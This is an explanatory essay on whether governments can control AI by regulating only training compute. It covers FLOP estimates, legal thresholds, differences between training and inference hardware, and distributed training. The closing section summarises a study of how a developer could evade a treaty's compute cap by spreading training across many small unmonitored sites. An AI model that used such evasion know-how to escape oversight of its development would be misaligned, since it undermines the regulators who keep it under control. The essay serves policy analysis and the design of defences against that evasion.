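# Controlling AI training compute while the hardware that runs models spreads freely

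## Training, running and copying a model

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computing power, or compute, it depends on. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks in a data centre, but a single server can often run a copy of the finished model. Many rules and proposals for advanced AI therefore apply to training, when the activity is large and visible. A government that took this approach to its extreme would strictly control training clusters and leave the cheaper hardware for running models unregulated. Whether that could work depends on how models are trained, what they cost to use and how easily they move from one computer to another.

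### The life of one model

Trinity Large, a language model from the American start-up Arcee AI, is a convenient example because the company has published it at four stages. Like other language models, it consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and some code. The code takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

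The weights begin as random numbers. In the first large training run, known as pre-training, the model predicts the next token in many passages of text, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training a model on 17 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, which were then new. The run lasted 33 days, according to company figures in The Decoder, and the bill was roughly $20 million, about half the venture capital Arcee had raised.

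Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. Post-training makes it useful. Engineers show the model examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or set it problems, score its attempts and strengthen whatever led to the successful ones (reinforcement learning). Light post-training takes very little compute. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, for example, had 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning, one for every 850 in pre-training, according to its model card. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) states that this kind of enhancement typically needs much less compute than pre-training. This may be less true now that developers put models through several successive rounds of reinforcement learning.

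After training, the developer deploys the model by copying its weights onto servers, where each copy answers requests, a process called inference. Arcee also put the weights of Trinity Large online for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Other companies keep their weights private and let customers send text to their servers and get text back.

A model can be trained further after its release. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, a later member of the family, was trained further for long chains of reasoning and for agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have exactly the same base model, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, so any differences between them come from work after pre-training. Outsiders can do such work too. The developers' project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, points users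 to two fine-tuning tools, one of which is the reinforcement-learning software that the GLM team itself uses.

### Counting the compute

The usual measure of training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication, and this total is also what legal thresholds for training runs count. Two standard approximations cover most purposes:

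training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Running a model takes two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training includes the same forward calculation, followed by a backward one that works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward calculation takes about four operations per weight for each token, which brings the total for training to about six.

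Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Much of such a model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion on any one token; in most of its layers the router picks 4 experts out of 256. For these models, the formulas take the number of active parameters, meaning those used on a given token. The machine still needs enough memory to store all the experts, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

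GLM-5, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, serves as a worked example. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reports 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 28.5 trillion training tokens for the base model. NVIDIA (2026) gives the same three figures for GLM-5.2, so the calculations also apply to that version.

- Training: 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.
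- Inference: 2 × 40 billion = 8 × 10^10 FLOP for each token.
- Tokens at which inference has used as much compute as training: 6.84 × 10^24 ÷ 8 × 10^10 = 85.5 trillion.

Under these approximations, inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. This holds for a model of any size because the number of parameters cancels out of the last line.

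One server producing 1,000 tokens a second would need about 2,700 years to produce 85.5 trillion tokens. Google would get through that many in about 19 hours at the monthly volume of 3.2 quadrillion tokens across all its products reported in its *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). The comparison is rough because Google runs many models of different sizes and counts tokens that the models read as well as those they write. Some tokens also take much less computation than others. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. The server reuses its earlier calculations for these tokens, so processing them takes a fraction of the usual computation. But even if only one in ten of Google's tokens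 required the full computation, Google would reach 85.5 trillion such tokens in about eight days. Sastry and colleagues had already judged in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference. Running one copy of a model for personal use does not require the industrial-scale computing needed to serve the public.

Both formulas omit some computation. The training figure for GLM-5 excludes post-training, so the true total is higher. The inference formula excludes attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that with a million tokens of text to work from, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor needed, although the formula predicts that it should need more because it has more active parameters.

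### Why training takes a cluster

The training formula gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large. The training took 33 days on 2,048 chips. A single chip working at the same rate would have needed about 185 years, and the job would not have fit in its memory. Besides the weights, training has to store the correction for each weight, the algorithm's running record of past corrections, and intermediate results from the forward calculation.

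The chips also have to exchange data constantly. Sirovatka and colleagues divided the cluster into 16 groups of 128 chips, and each group held one complete working copy of the model, spread across its chips. For most of the run, each training step covered about 134 million tokens, split among the groups. At the end of each step, the groups had to combine their corrections to keep all 16 copies identical before the next step could start. The published batch sizes imply about 139,000 steps, or one about every twenty seconds for 33 days. A fault in one machine can hold up all the others, so the team kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off if three minutes passed without a completed step.

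A run like this takes longer on slower chips but is still possible. Lucas Atkins of Arcee told VentureBeat that the previous generation of Nvidia hardware could have completed it in two to three months.

Running a model takes much less coordination than training it. The weights don't change, so copies have no corrections to pool, and a hundred of them can run in a hundred buildings with no link between them. Each copy needs enough fast memory to hold the weights and the text it is processing, and enough chips to supply that memory and answer at a tolerable speed. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one server with four AMD accelerators. By the formula, pre-training that model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice as much as for Trinity Large.

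### Why copies spread and stay

A model's weights are stored in files that can be copied. At the usual 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, GLM-5's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer in a little over three hours. The sender keeps the original, and the copy works equally well. Whoever makes the copy pays for storage and bandwidth but not for training. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case on the contrast between trained models, which are as easy to share as data and algorithms, and chips, which are physical objects that must be manufactured and shipped.

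Nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. A website can take down a download page, but the copies already downloaded will still run without any contact with the developer, who generally has no way of knowing where they all are. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can cut off a customer or withdraw a model, but it loses that power over any copy that gets out.

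### Quantization, distillation and test-time compute

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, which lowers the model's quality somewhat. It shrinks GLM-5 from 1.5 terabytes to about 740 gigabytes at 8 bits and 370 at 4. Developers now prepare for quantization during training. The GLM-5 Team, for example, simulated 4-bit storage during fine-tuning so that the model would lose less accuracy.

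Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without receiving its weights. DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model.

Test-time compute is the compute a model spends while answering, for instance on a long chain of reasoning or many attempts at the same problem. By the formula, a 100,000-token answer from GLM-5 takes 200 times as much compute as a 500-token one, and on hard problems the longer answer is often better. DeepSeek-AI found that the small V4-Flash came close to the much larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it was allowed to reason for longer, but it stayed behind on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

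### The training-only regime

Under a training-only regime, a public authority monitors every cluster that could train an advanced model. It may set a training cap, which forbids runs above a stated amount of compute, or a training trigger, which allows them but imposes duties such as reporting, testing or security. The regime does not cover inference hardware, meaning chips and machines that run finished models well but train large ones poorly. Firms can make this hardware as cheap and efficient as they like, anyone can buy it, and owners don't have to tell the authority which models they run on it.

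A regime that controls only training compute acts on a model once, while it is being made. This is enough only if the authority can tell a training cluster from other hardware, the weights stay with people it has some hold over, and later changes add little to what the model could do at the end of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the corresponding technical problems as open: classifying computing workloads, preventing model theft and designing models that resist modification. The regime's effectiveness also depends on how much someone outside the authority's reach could do with a capable set of weights on the hardware it deliberately leaves unrestricted.

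## The case for controlling only the training stage

The main attraction of a training-only regime is that it would affect very few people. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so an authority could regulate those companies and leave everyone else's computers alone. Sastry and colleagues think it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every use of a model, and they would exempt small-scale computing from compute governance altogether. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability, does not propose policing home computers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who set out MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that anyone could monitor such machines and think it would be wrong to try.

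The argument that an authority can safely stop at training has five premises:

1. Dangerous capability takes a very large amount of training compute.
2. The authority can find the hardware for such training and tell it apart from hardware that only runs models.
3. Weights stay with people who answer to the regulator.
4. Training settles what a model can do, and little that happens afterwards adds to it.
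5. Anyone who obtains weights anyway can do little with them without a data centre.

### What caps and triggers depend on

A training cap keeps people from building dangerous models. If the cap is set below the point where models become dangerous, someone who steals a permitted model gets nothing very harmful, however good their hardware is. The case for a cap therefore doesn't depend on premises 3 and 5, which concern where weights go and who can use them. It does depend on premises 1, 2 and 4. Without premise 1, someone could build a dangerous model within the limit. Without premise 2, a training run above the limit could go unnoticed. Without premise 4, people could improve a permitted model until it became dangerous.

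Controlling training alone works only if the cap comes early enough. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference too, and by more invasive means. A late cap has this problem with every model already trained above it. MIRI's team estimated that, as of mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with open weights. The draft treaty bans further training of these models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, but it does not try to stop people from using them.

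Under a training trigger, developers can still build dangerous models. The weights of these models could do great harm in the wrong hands, so the trigger depends heavily on premise 3, that the weights stay with people the regulator can hold to account. If the weights leak, the only protection left is premise 5, that the new holder lacks the machines to do much with them, so at least one of these two premises must be true. The trigger also depends on the other three premises, because the regulator must set the threshold low enough to catch every dangerous model, find developers who fail to report, and be able to rely on its test results after a model's release.

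A cap is more robust but has a much larger downside, since everyone gives up whatever good the larger models would have done. Scher and colleagues accept that downside, and say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Why compute makes a good lever

Governments could also try to steer AI through data, algorithms or skilled people. Sastry and colleagues prefer compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies make the chips.

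Large clusters are hard to hide. One that Amazon announced, with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. Published algorithms are harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. An inspector can also count chips and look up their speed and memory, but nobody has a good measure of talent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design when Sastry and colleagues were writing in early 2024.

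Sastry and colleagues rate trained models as much harder to govern than compute, scoring them low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. They argue for regulating development partly because an authority could not realistically find every copy of a model, criminals or foreign states may steal the weights, and a single copy can do disproportionate damage, for instance by designing a pathogen that then spreads from person to person. These are good reasons to act during training, but also to worry about any dangerous model that gets through, and Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment to accompany rules on development.

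### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

Existing law uses training compute thresholds to trigger duties. The table compares the main American and European thresholds with MIRI's proposal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU threshold as in force and the US federal one as revoked, and notes that neither imposes duties on inference.

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above the threshold | Status, autumn 2026 |
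|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents, with further duties above a revenue limit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
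| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Developer had to notify the government and share security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| MIRI draft treaty: monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty: post-training | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty: any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |

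A compute threshold needs a rule for what to count. The EU AI Act counts everything a developer does to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, and that measuring every fine-tuned version would be very burdensome and of little benefit. The 1% figure predates today's repeated rounds of reinforcement learning.

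By the formula in the previous section, GLM-5's pre-training took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times MIRI's limit but under the EU's. Another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training, a little under half the pre-training compute, would bring the model into the EU's top tier. If only pre-training counted, no amount of post-training could move it into that tier.

MIRI's draft has the most careful definitions. It defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. It requires developers to count the higher of the operations they performed and the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, so the choice of number format cannot lower the total. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) deals with distillation by adding the teacher model's training compute to the student's. Otherwise a developer could use a teacher trained with a lot of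 compute to train a student with little, and report only the student's compute.

Even a careful definition works only if developers count their compute honestly. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the American, European and British arrangements all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

Treaty proposals differ widely on how much compute should trigger a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, but only four give figures, ranging from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP in an earlier group of proposals.

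Several of these plans also restrict more than training. Aguirre would limit the speed at which anyone may run a model to 10^20 operations per second. MIRI would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, whatever its owner uses it for. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so an owner could not easily use unmonitored hardware to exceed MIRI's cap. A training-only regime would lack this protection, because inspectors would have to decide in advance which clusters were for training.

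### Does dangerous capability take a lot of compute?

The evidence for premise 1 starts with scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. As developers add compute, together with data and parameters, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve. Lower error generally goes with better performance on practical tasks.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared two open-weight models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which holds several factors other than training compute constant. The larger model had nine times as much training compute and scored higher regardless of how many tokens the two models used to answer. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* claims more broadly that the leading language models have consistently been those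 with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

It is much harder to say how much compute a particular dangerous capability requires. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic in the GPT-3 family of models. Early versions could barely add or multiply, but performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. This may not matter much to a regulator, since an attacker may also need the exact answer.

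According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and a FLOP count measures neither. Some specialised models may be dangerous even at low compute, a limitation that Sastry and colleagues also list.

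Premise 1 is plausible for general-purpose models at the frontier, where a new capability tends to appear first, but it doesn't stay true of that capability for long.

### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and ways of selecting data, and each improvement lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that these advances are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Scher and colleagues use a figure of three times a year, from work by Ho and colleagues in 2024. The two rates don't look very different, but over several years both have drastic effects. For a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, they give:

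| Years from now | Doubling every nine months | Three times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP |

If a model only just reaches the EU's training compute threshold today, an equally capable model would need well below that amount within a year. Within three years, someone could train one under MIRI's much lower cap.

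Computation also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If both trends continued for five years, a training run that costs $20 million today, as Trinity Large's did, would cost between $16,000 and $38,000. This extrapolation is only a rough guide, because progress could slow, and salaries and data will not get cheaper as fast as chip time. But progress would have to slow a great deal for a fixed threshold to stay meaningful for a decade.

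Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold gain, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry most about such jumps because they might come with little warning. For this reason, the treaty includes a ban on research into more efficient training, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Without the ban, they reason, the threshold would have to keep falling until it reached consumer computers.

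### Hooker's objection and the reply to it

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed number to be useful. Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, for instance, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data and better training techniques. Thresholds also don't count test-time compute, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns could lift a model from below a threshold to the level of those above it.

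Hooker's examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameter counts, not training compute. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text may have taken more compute to train than a large model trained on little. According to Ruiloba Portilla, developers have been moving in this direction, with models shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, while the amount of training text has grown. Still, the estimates of algorithmic progress support Hooker's general point without these examples.

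She also complains that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. This is a fair criticism, and the thresholds in treaty proposals differ by a factor of a million, which suggests that their drafters had no firmer basis. When she wrote, no deployed model reached the American threshold, but smaller models were already producing toxic text and leaking memorised private data. She suspects that governments were preparing for hypothetical future risks and neglecting present ones.

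Heim and Koessler answer her by name. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but say that she overlooks what thresholds are for. A threshold should work as a first filter that picks out a small number of models for closer attention. Tests of what those models can do then determine which safeguards they need. The EU treats online platforms similarly. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users have to assess the risks they pose, but the number of users doesn't determine what they must do about those risks. Compute has a great advantage as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright, should not depend on compute at all.

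This is a good defence of triggers but a much weaker one of caps. A company that crosses a trigger by mistake has to write some reports and run some tests, but a cap stops the project, and the company gets no later chance to show that its model is harmless. Heim and Koessler themselves say that cruder measures should carry lighter obligations, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. MIRI proposes the opposite, a ban that starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU asks for tests.

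Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low compute limit because they think setting it too high could kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe much lower will find the same limit absurdly strict, and FLOP counts can't resolve that disagreement.

A training compute threshold does not help with dangerous models that fall below it, because only models above the threshold receive closer testing.

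### Which way a threshold should move

Both sides of this debate want thresholds that can change, but they disagree on the direction. There is pressure to raise them because a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Regulators may not have the staff to oversee so many, and smaller companies would face rules that lawmakers designed for the largest. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The AI Act allows such updates but has no formula for them. Hooker would have the threshold adjust automatically each year to cover a fixed percentile of new models, using several measures besides compute.

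Algorithmic progress, by contrast, is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving a threshold in each direction and conclude that the right direction isn't obvious. It depends largely on what the threshold is for. A regulator that wants early warning of new capabilities should watch the largest runs, and can raise the threshold as they grow. One that wants to keep a known capability out of circulation has to lower the threshold as the capability takes less compute to achieve. Hooker's percentile would work for the first purpose but not the second, since last year's dangerous model could drop out of the top group even as it became easier to build.

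The MIRI treaty is of the second kind. In an emergency, its technical director could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. If 10^24 FLOP were just enough to train a dangerous model now, and research continued at its past rate, training the same model would take only 10^22 FLOP in four to five years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, could do that in a week.

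## Whether training hardware can be told apart from inference hardware

To control only training, an authority must list the machines it covers before anyone uses them. Training and inference make different demands on a machine, and designers can make a chip much better at one than the other. But most AI chips on sale can do both, and new training methods are reducing the differences a regulator would rely on.

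### What training needs that inference doesn't

Memory is the easiest difference to measure. The table gives the bytes a machine needs for each parameter in a common training set-up, which uses 16-bit arithmetic and an optimizer (the algorithm that turns corrections into new weights) called Adam.

| | Training | Inference, 16-bit | Inference, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Current corrections | 2 | 0 | 0 |
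| High-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimizer's record of past corrections | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bytes per parameter** | **16** | **2** | **0.5** |
| GLM-5, 744 billion parameters | 11.9 TB | 1.5 TB | 0.37 TB |
| H100 chips needed to hold that much | 149 | 19 | 5 |

Some newer optimizers keep a shorter record and save about four bytes. The table also leaves out temporary storage, which holds intermediate results during training and a cache of the text so far during inference. The cache can grow very large when a model works on long documents.

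Training keeps a high-precision copy of the weights because most corrections to them are tiny. The usual 16-bit training format rounds away any change smaller than about one five-hundredth of a weight's value, so without the copy, small corrections would never add up. A finished model receives no corrections, which is why it can run at 4 bits. But developers have started to do much of the multiplication in training at 8 bits, so low precision is a weaker sign of an inference chip than it used to be.

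Training and inference are also usually limited by different parts of the chip. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, or roughly 295 operations for each byte. A dense model answering one user needs about one operation per byte, because it uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time unless the server handles many users together. In training, the chip applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In a simulation of inference with a 405-billion-parameter model in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024), 64 times the memory bandwidth cut the response time from 8.8 seconds to 0.52. A designer can therefore remove many of a chip's arithmetic units and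 still have a good inference chip.

Training and inference also differ in the links they need between chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), large-scale training joins thousands of chips with fast connections, while efficient inference needs groups of a few dozen to the low hundreds. Separate groups running a model exchange little more than text, so limiting link speed between groups would hinder training far more than inference. According to the same work, such a limit is feasible within a year. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit also identified link speed as the main difference between data-centre chips and consumer ones, but warned that training over slow links might become practical.

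### From GPUs to hard-wired chips

General-purpose graphics processors (GPUs) can both train and run models, and an owner can switch between the two without changing the hardware. Chips with a model's weights built into the circuit are at the other extreme.

| Hardware | Example | What stands in the way of training | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose GPU | Nvidia B300 | Nothing | On sale |
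| Digital inference accelerator | Groq LPU | Little memory on each chip, software written for inference | On sale |
| Analog in-memory chip | IBM's phase-change memory chips | Slow and imprecise rewriting of weights | Mostly laboratory devices, a few small commercial products |
| Photonic chip | Lightmatter's 2025 processor | Limited precision, heavy reliance on ordinary electronics | Mostly laboratory devices, early commercial systems from Q.ANT |
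| Hard-wired chip | Taalas HC1 | Fixed weights | Early product, with access online |

Digital inference accelerators are the hardest to classify. They do the same kind of multiplication as GPUs, and their owners can load new weights at any time. A shortage of memory makes them inefficient for training, but someone with enough of them could spread the work across many chips and write the training software they lack. Some designs are more restrictive. IBM's research chip NorthPole, for example, calculates only with integers of 8 bits or fewer, which suits running a finished model much better than making the small corrections to weights that training requires.

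An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as a physical property of a memory cell, such as its electrical conductance. The chip applies voltages to rows of cells, and the resulting currents add up to the output, so it doesn't have to move the weights to a separate processor. This saves a lot of energy in inference. In training, the chip would have to rewrite its cells repeatedly, but in many designs the cells are slow to rewrite, can be set only approximately and eventually wear out. Other analog designs use ordinary digital memory cells, which don't have these problems.

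Photonic chips, which use light to multiply, are limited by their precision and by the electronics around them, but neither limit is fundamental. Researchers have already trained small networks on photonic hardware and with analog memory. An exemption for all "analog" or "photonic" hardware could therefore eventually cover training machines that nobody can build today.

Taalas wired the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, into its HC1 chip. The chip accepts small add-on adjustments, but changing the base weights requires manufacturing a new chip. A software update cannot make the HC1 capable of pre-training.

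The chips most firmly confined to inference are also the least mature, and so far they run small models. Large models mostly run on GPUs or digital accelerators, the two types that are hardest to regulate.

### Reinforcement learning on inference hardware

Pre-training fits the description of one big, tightly linked cluster, but reinforcement learning does so much less well because a large part of the work is running the model to produce attempts for scoring.

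By the formulas given earlier, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. If a developer trains on everything the model writes, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. If the model makes sixteen equally long attempts and the developer trains on only four, the share rises to 57%. Generation often takes a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, because memory usually limits its speed.

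In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate the model's attempts don't need to store optimizer state or have fast links to one another. They periodically receive new weights and send back text. The American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way in 2025. Contributors' GPUs in different places generated the attempts, and a separate cluster updated the weights. Under rules that covered only training hardware, a company could generate attempts on as much unregulated inference hardware as it could afford, and would need a licence only for the cluster that updates the weights.

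Digital accelerators are well suited to generating training text with the model being trained. Hard-wired chips are poorly suited to this because training soon changes the model from the version built into the circuit, but they could still generate training text for another model.

A regulator could count all the generated tokens towards a model's training total, but the regime doesn't require owners of inference hardware to report what they run. The regulator could instead monitor the machines. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. The users in those tests were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested the method on people trying to fool it, and it is less accurate when users split a job between cloud providers. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms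 at scale. If 10 clusters in 1,000 were training illegally and the classifier was wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it would flag about 50 innocent clusters along with the guilty ones. Reinforcement learning would also look like inference while the model is generating tokens, because that half of the process is inference.

### Training over ordinary networks

Pre-training, too, is becoming less dependent on fast links. In an ordinary run, all the groups of chips combine their corrections after every step, which was about every twenty seconds for Trinity Large. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes, which they can heavily compress before sending. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that this could in theory require less than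 100 megabits a second, which a home internet connection can provide. Links in modern data centres are thousands of times faster.

The largest published run of this type that Rahman found is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that participants trained over the internet. It took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's proposed cap and a twentieth of the EU threshold. That is eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula. Covenant's participants compressed their updates 146-fold with little loss of quality, and their chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The method succeeded in producing a model that matched Llama-2-70B, but Llama-2-70B dates from 2023, and the result was far from the frontier.

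Companies have commercial reasons to improve these techniques. Google researchers published a version in 2026 that tolerates hardware failures and mixes different kinds of chips in one run. Another proposal that Rahman describes would join 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre to get around the limits of local power grids. A regulator could hardly overlook sites of that size but might miss small ones.

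### How well a developer could hide

Rahman examined whether a determined developer could get around the draft treaty from MIRI, the institute where he works. He assumed that the developer had about two years, that no site could exceed the computing speed of 16 H100s, the treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters, and that the sites had only a 100-megabit connection with a delay of a tenth of a second. His simulator adds up the sites' raw compute, then reduces the total to account for infrequent averaging, compression and differences between the copies. It reduces the total again if the model is too small for the amount of training, which happens because a small site can't hold a large model.

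| Target after the first reduction | Sites | Chips per site | Hardware cost | Value after both reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 2 | 16 H100 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | 16 GH200 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 50 A100 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (California threshold) | 4,706 | 16 H100 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

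The last column is the compute that a normal, well-planned run would need for an equally good model. For the smallest target, two machines are enough to break MIRI's cap, so the limit of 16 H100s has less margin than it appears to. For the largest target, the developer spends $3.8 billion on hardware for a model that a well-planned run could match with about a fifth of the nominal compute. Rahman thinks the second reduction is too large for moderately overtrained models, because developers often want a small model that is cheaper to run.

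The figures for the smaller targets are more trustworthy than those for the larger ones. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to as much as 300 times the model size and 250 times the number of copies. He also assumed that the developer would have tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text and could keep the operation secret for two years. With a six-month run, the developer still exceeded the relevant thresholds. Rahman acknowledges that the exact figures beyond 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain, but the results for the smaller thresholds don't depend on them.

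Monitoring internet traffic would probably not expose such a network. Each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, the traffic is encrypted, and the operator can disguise its timing. Rahman has more confidence in chip registries, short-notice inspections, financial investigation and rewards for whistleblowers, particularly because hundreds of sites need a lot of staff. He rates whistleblower schemes as weak and registries as only moderately effective against a government hiding its own project.

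He also proposes requiring registration for anyone with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half. But it fits badly with a regime meant to control only training, because a good inference machine needs a lot of memory. A server holding GLM-5 at 16 bits would exceed the limit even if its owner never trained anything.

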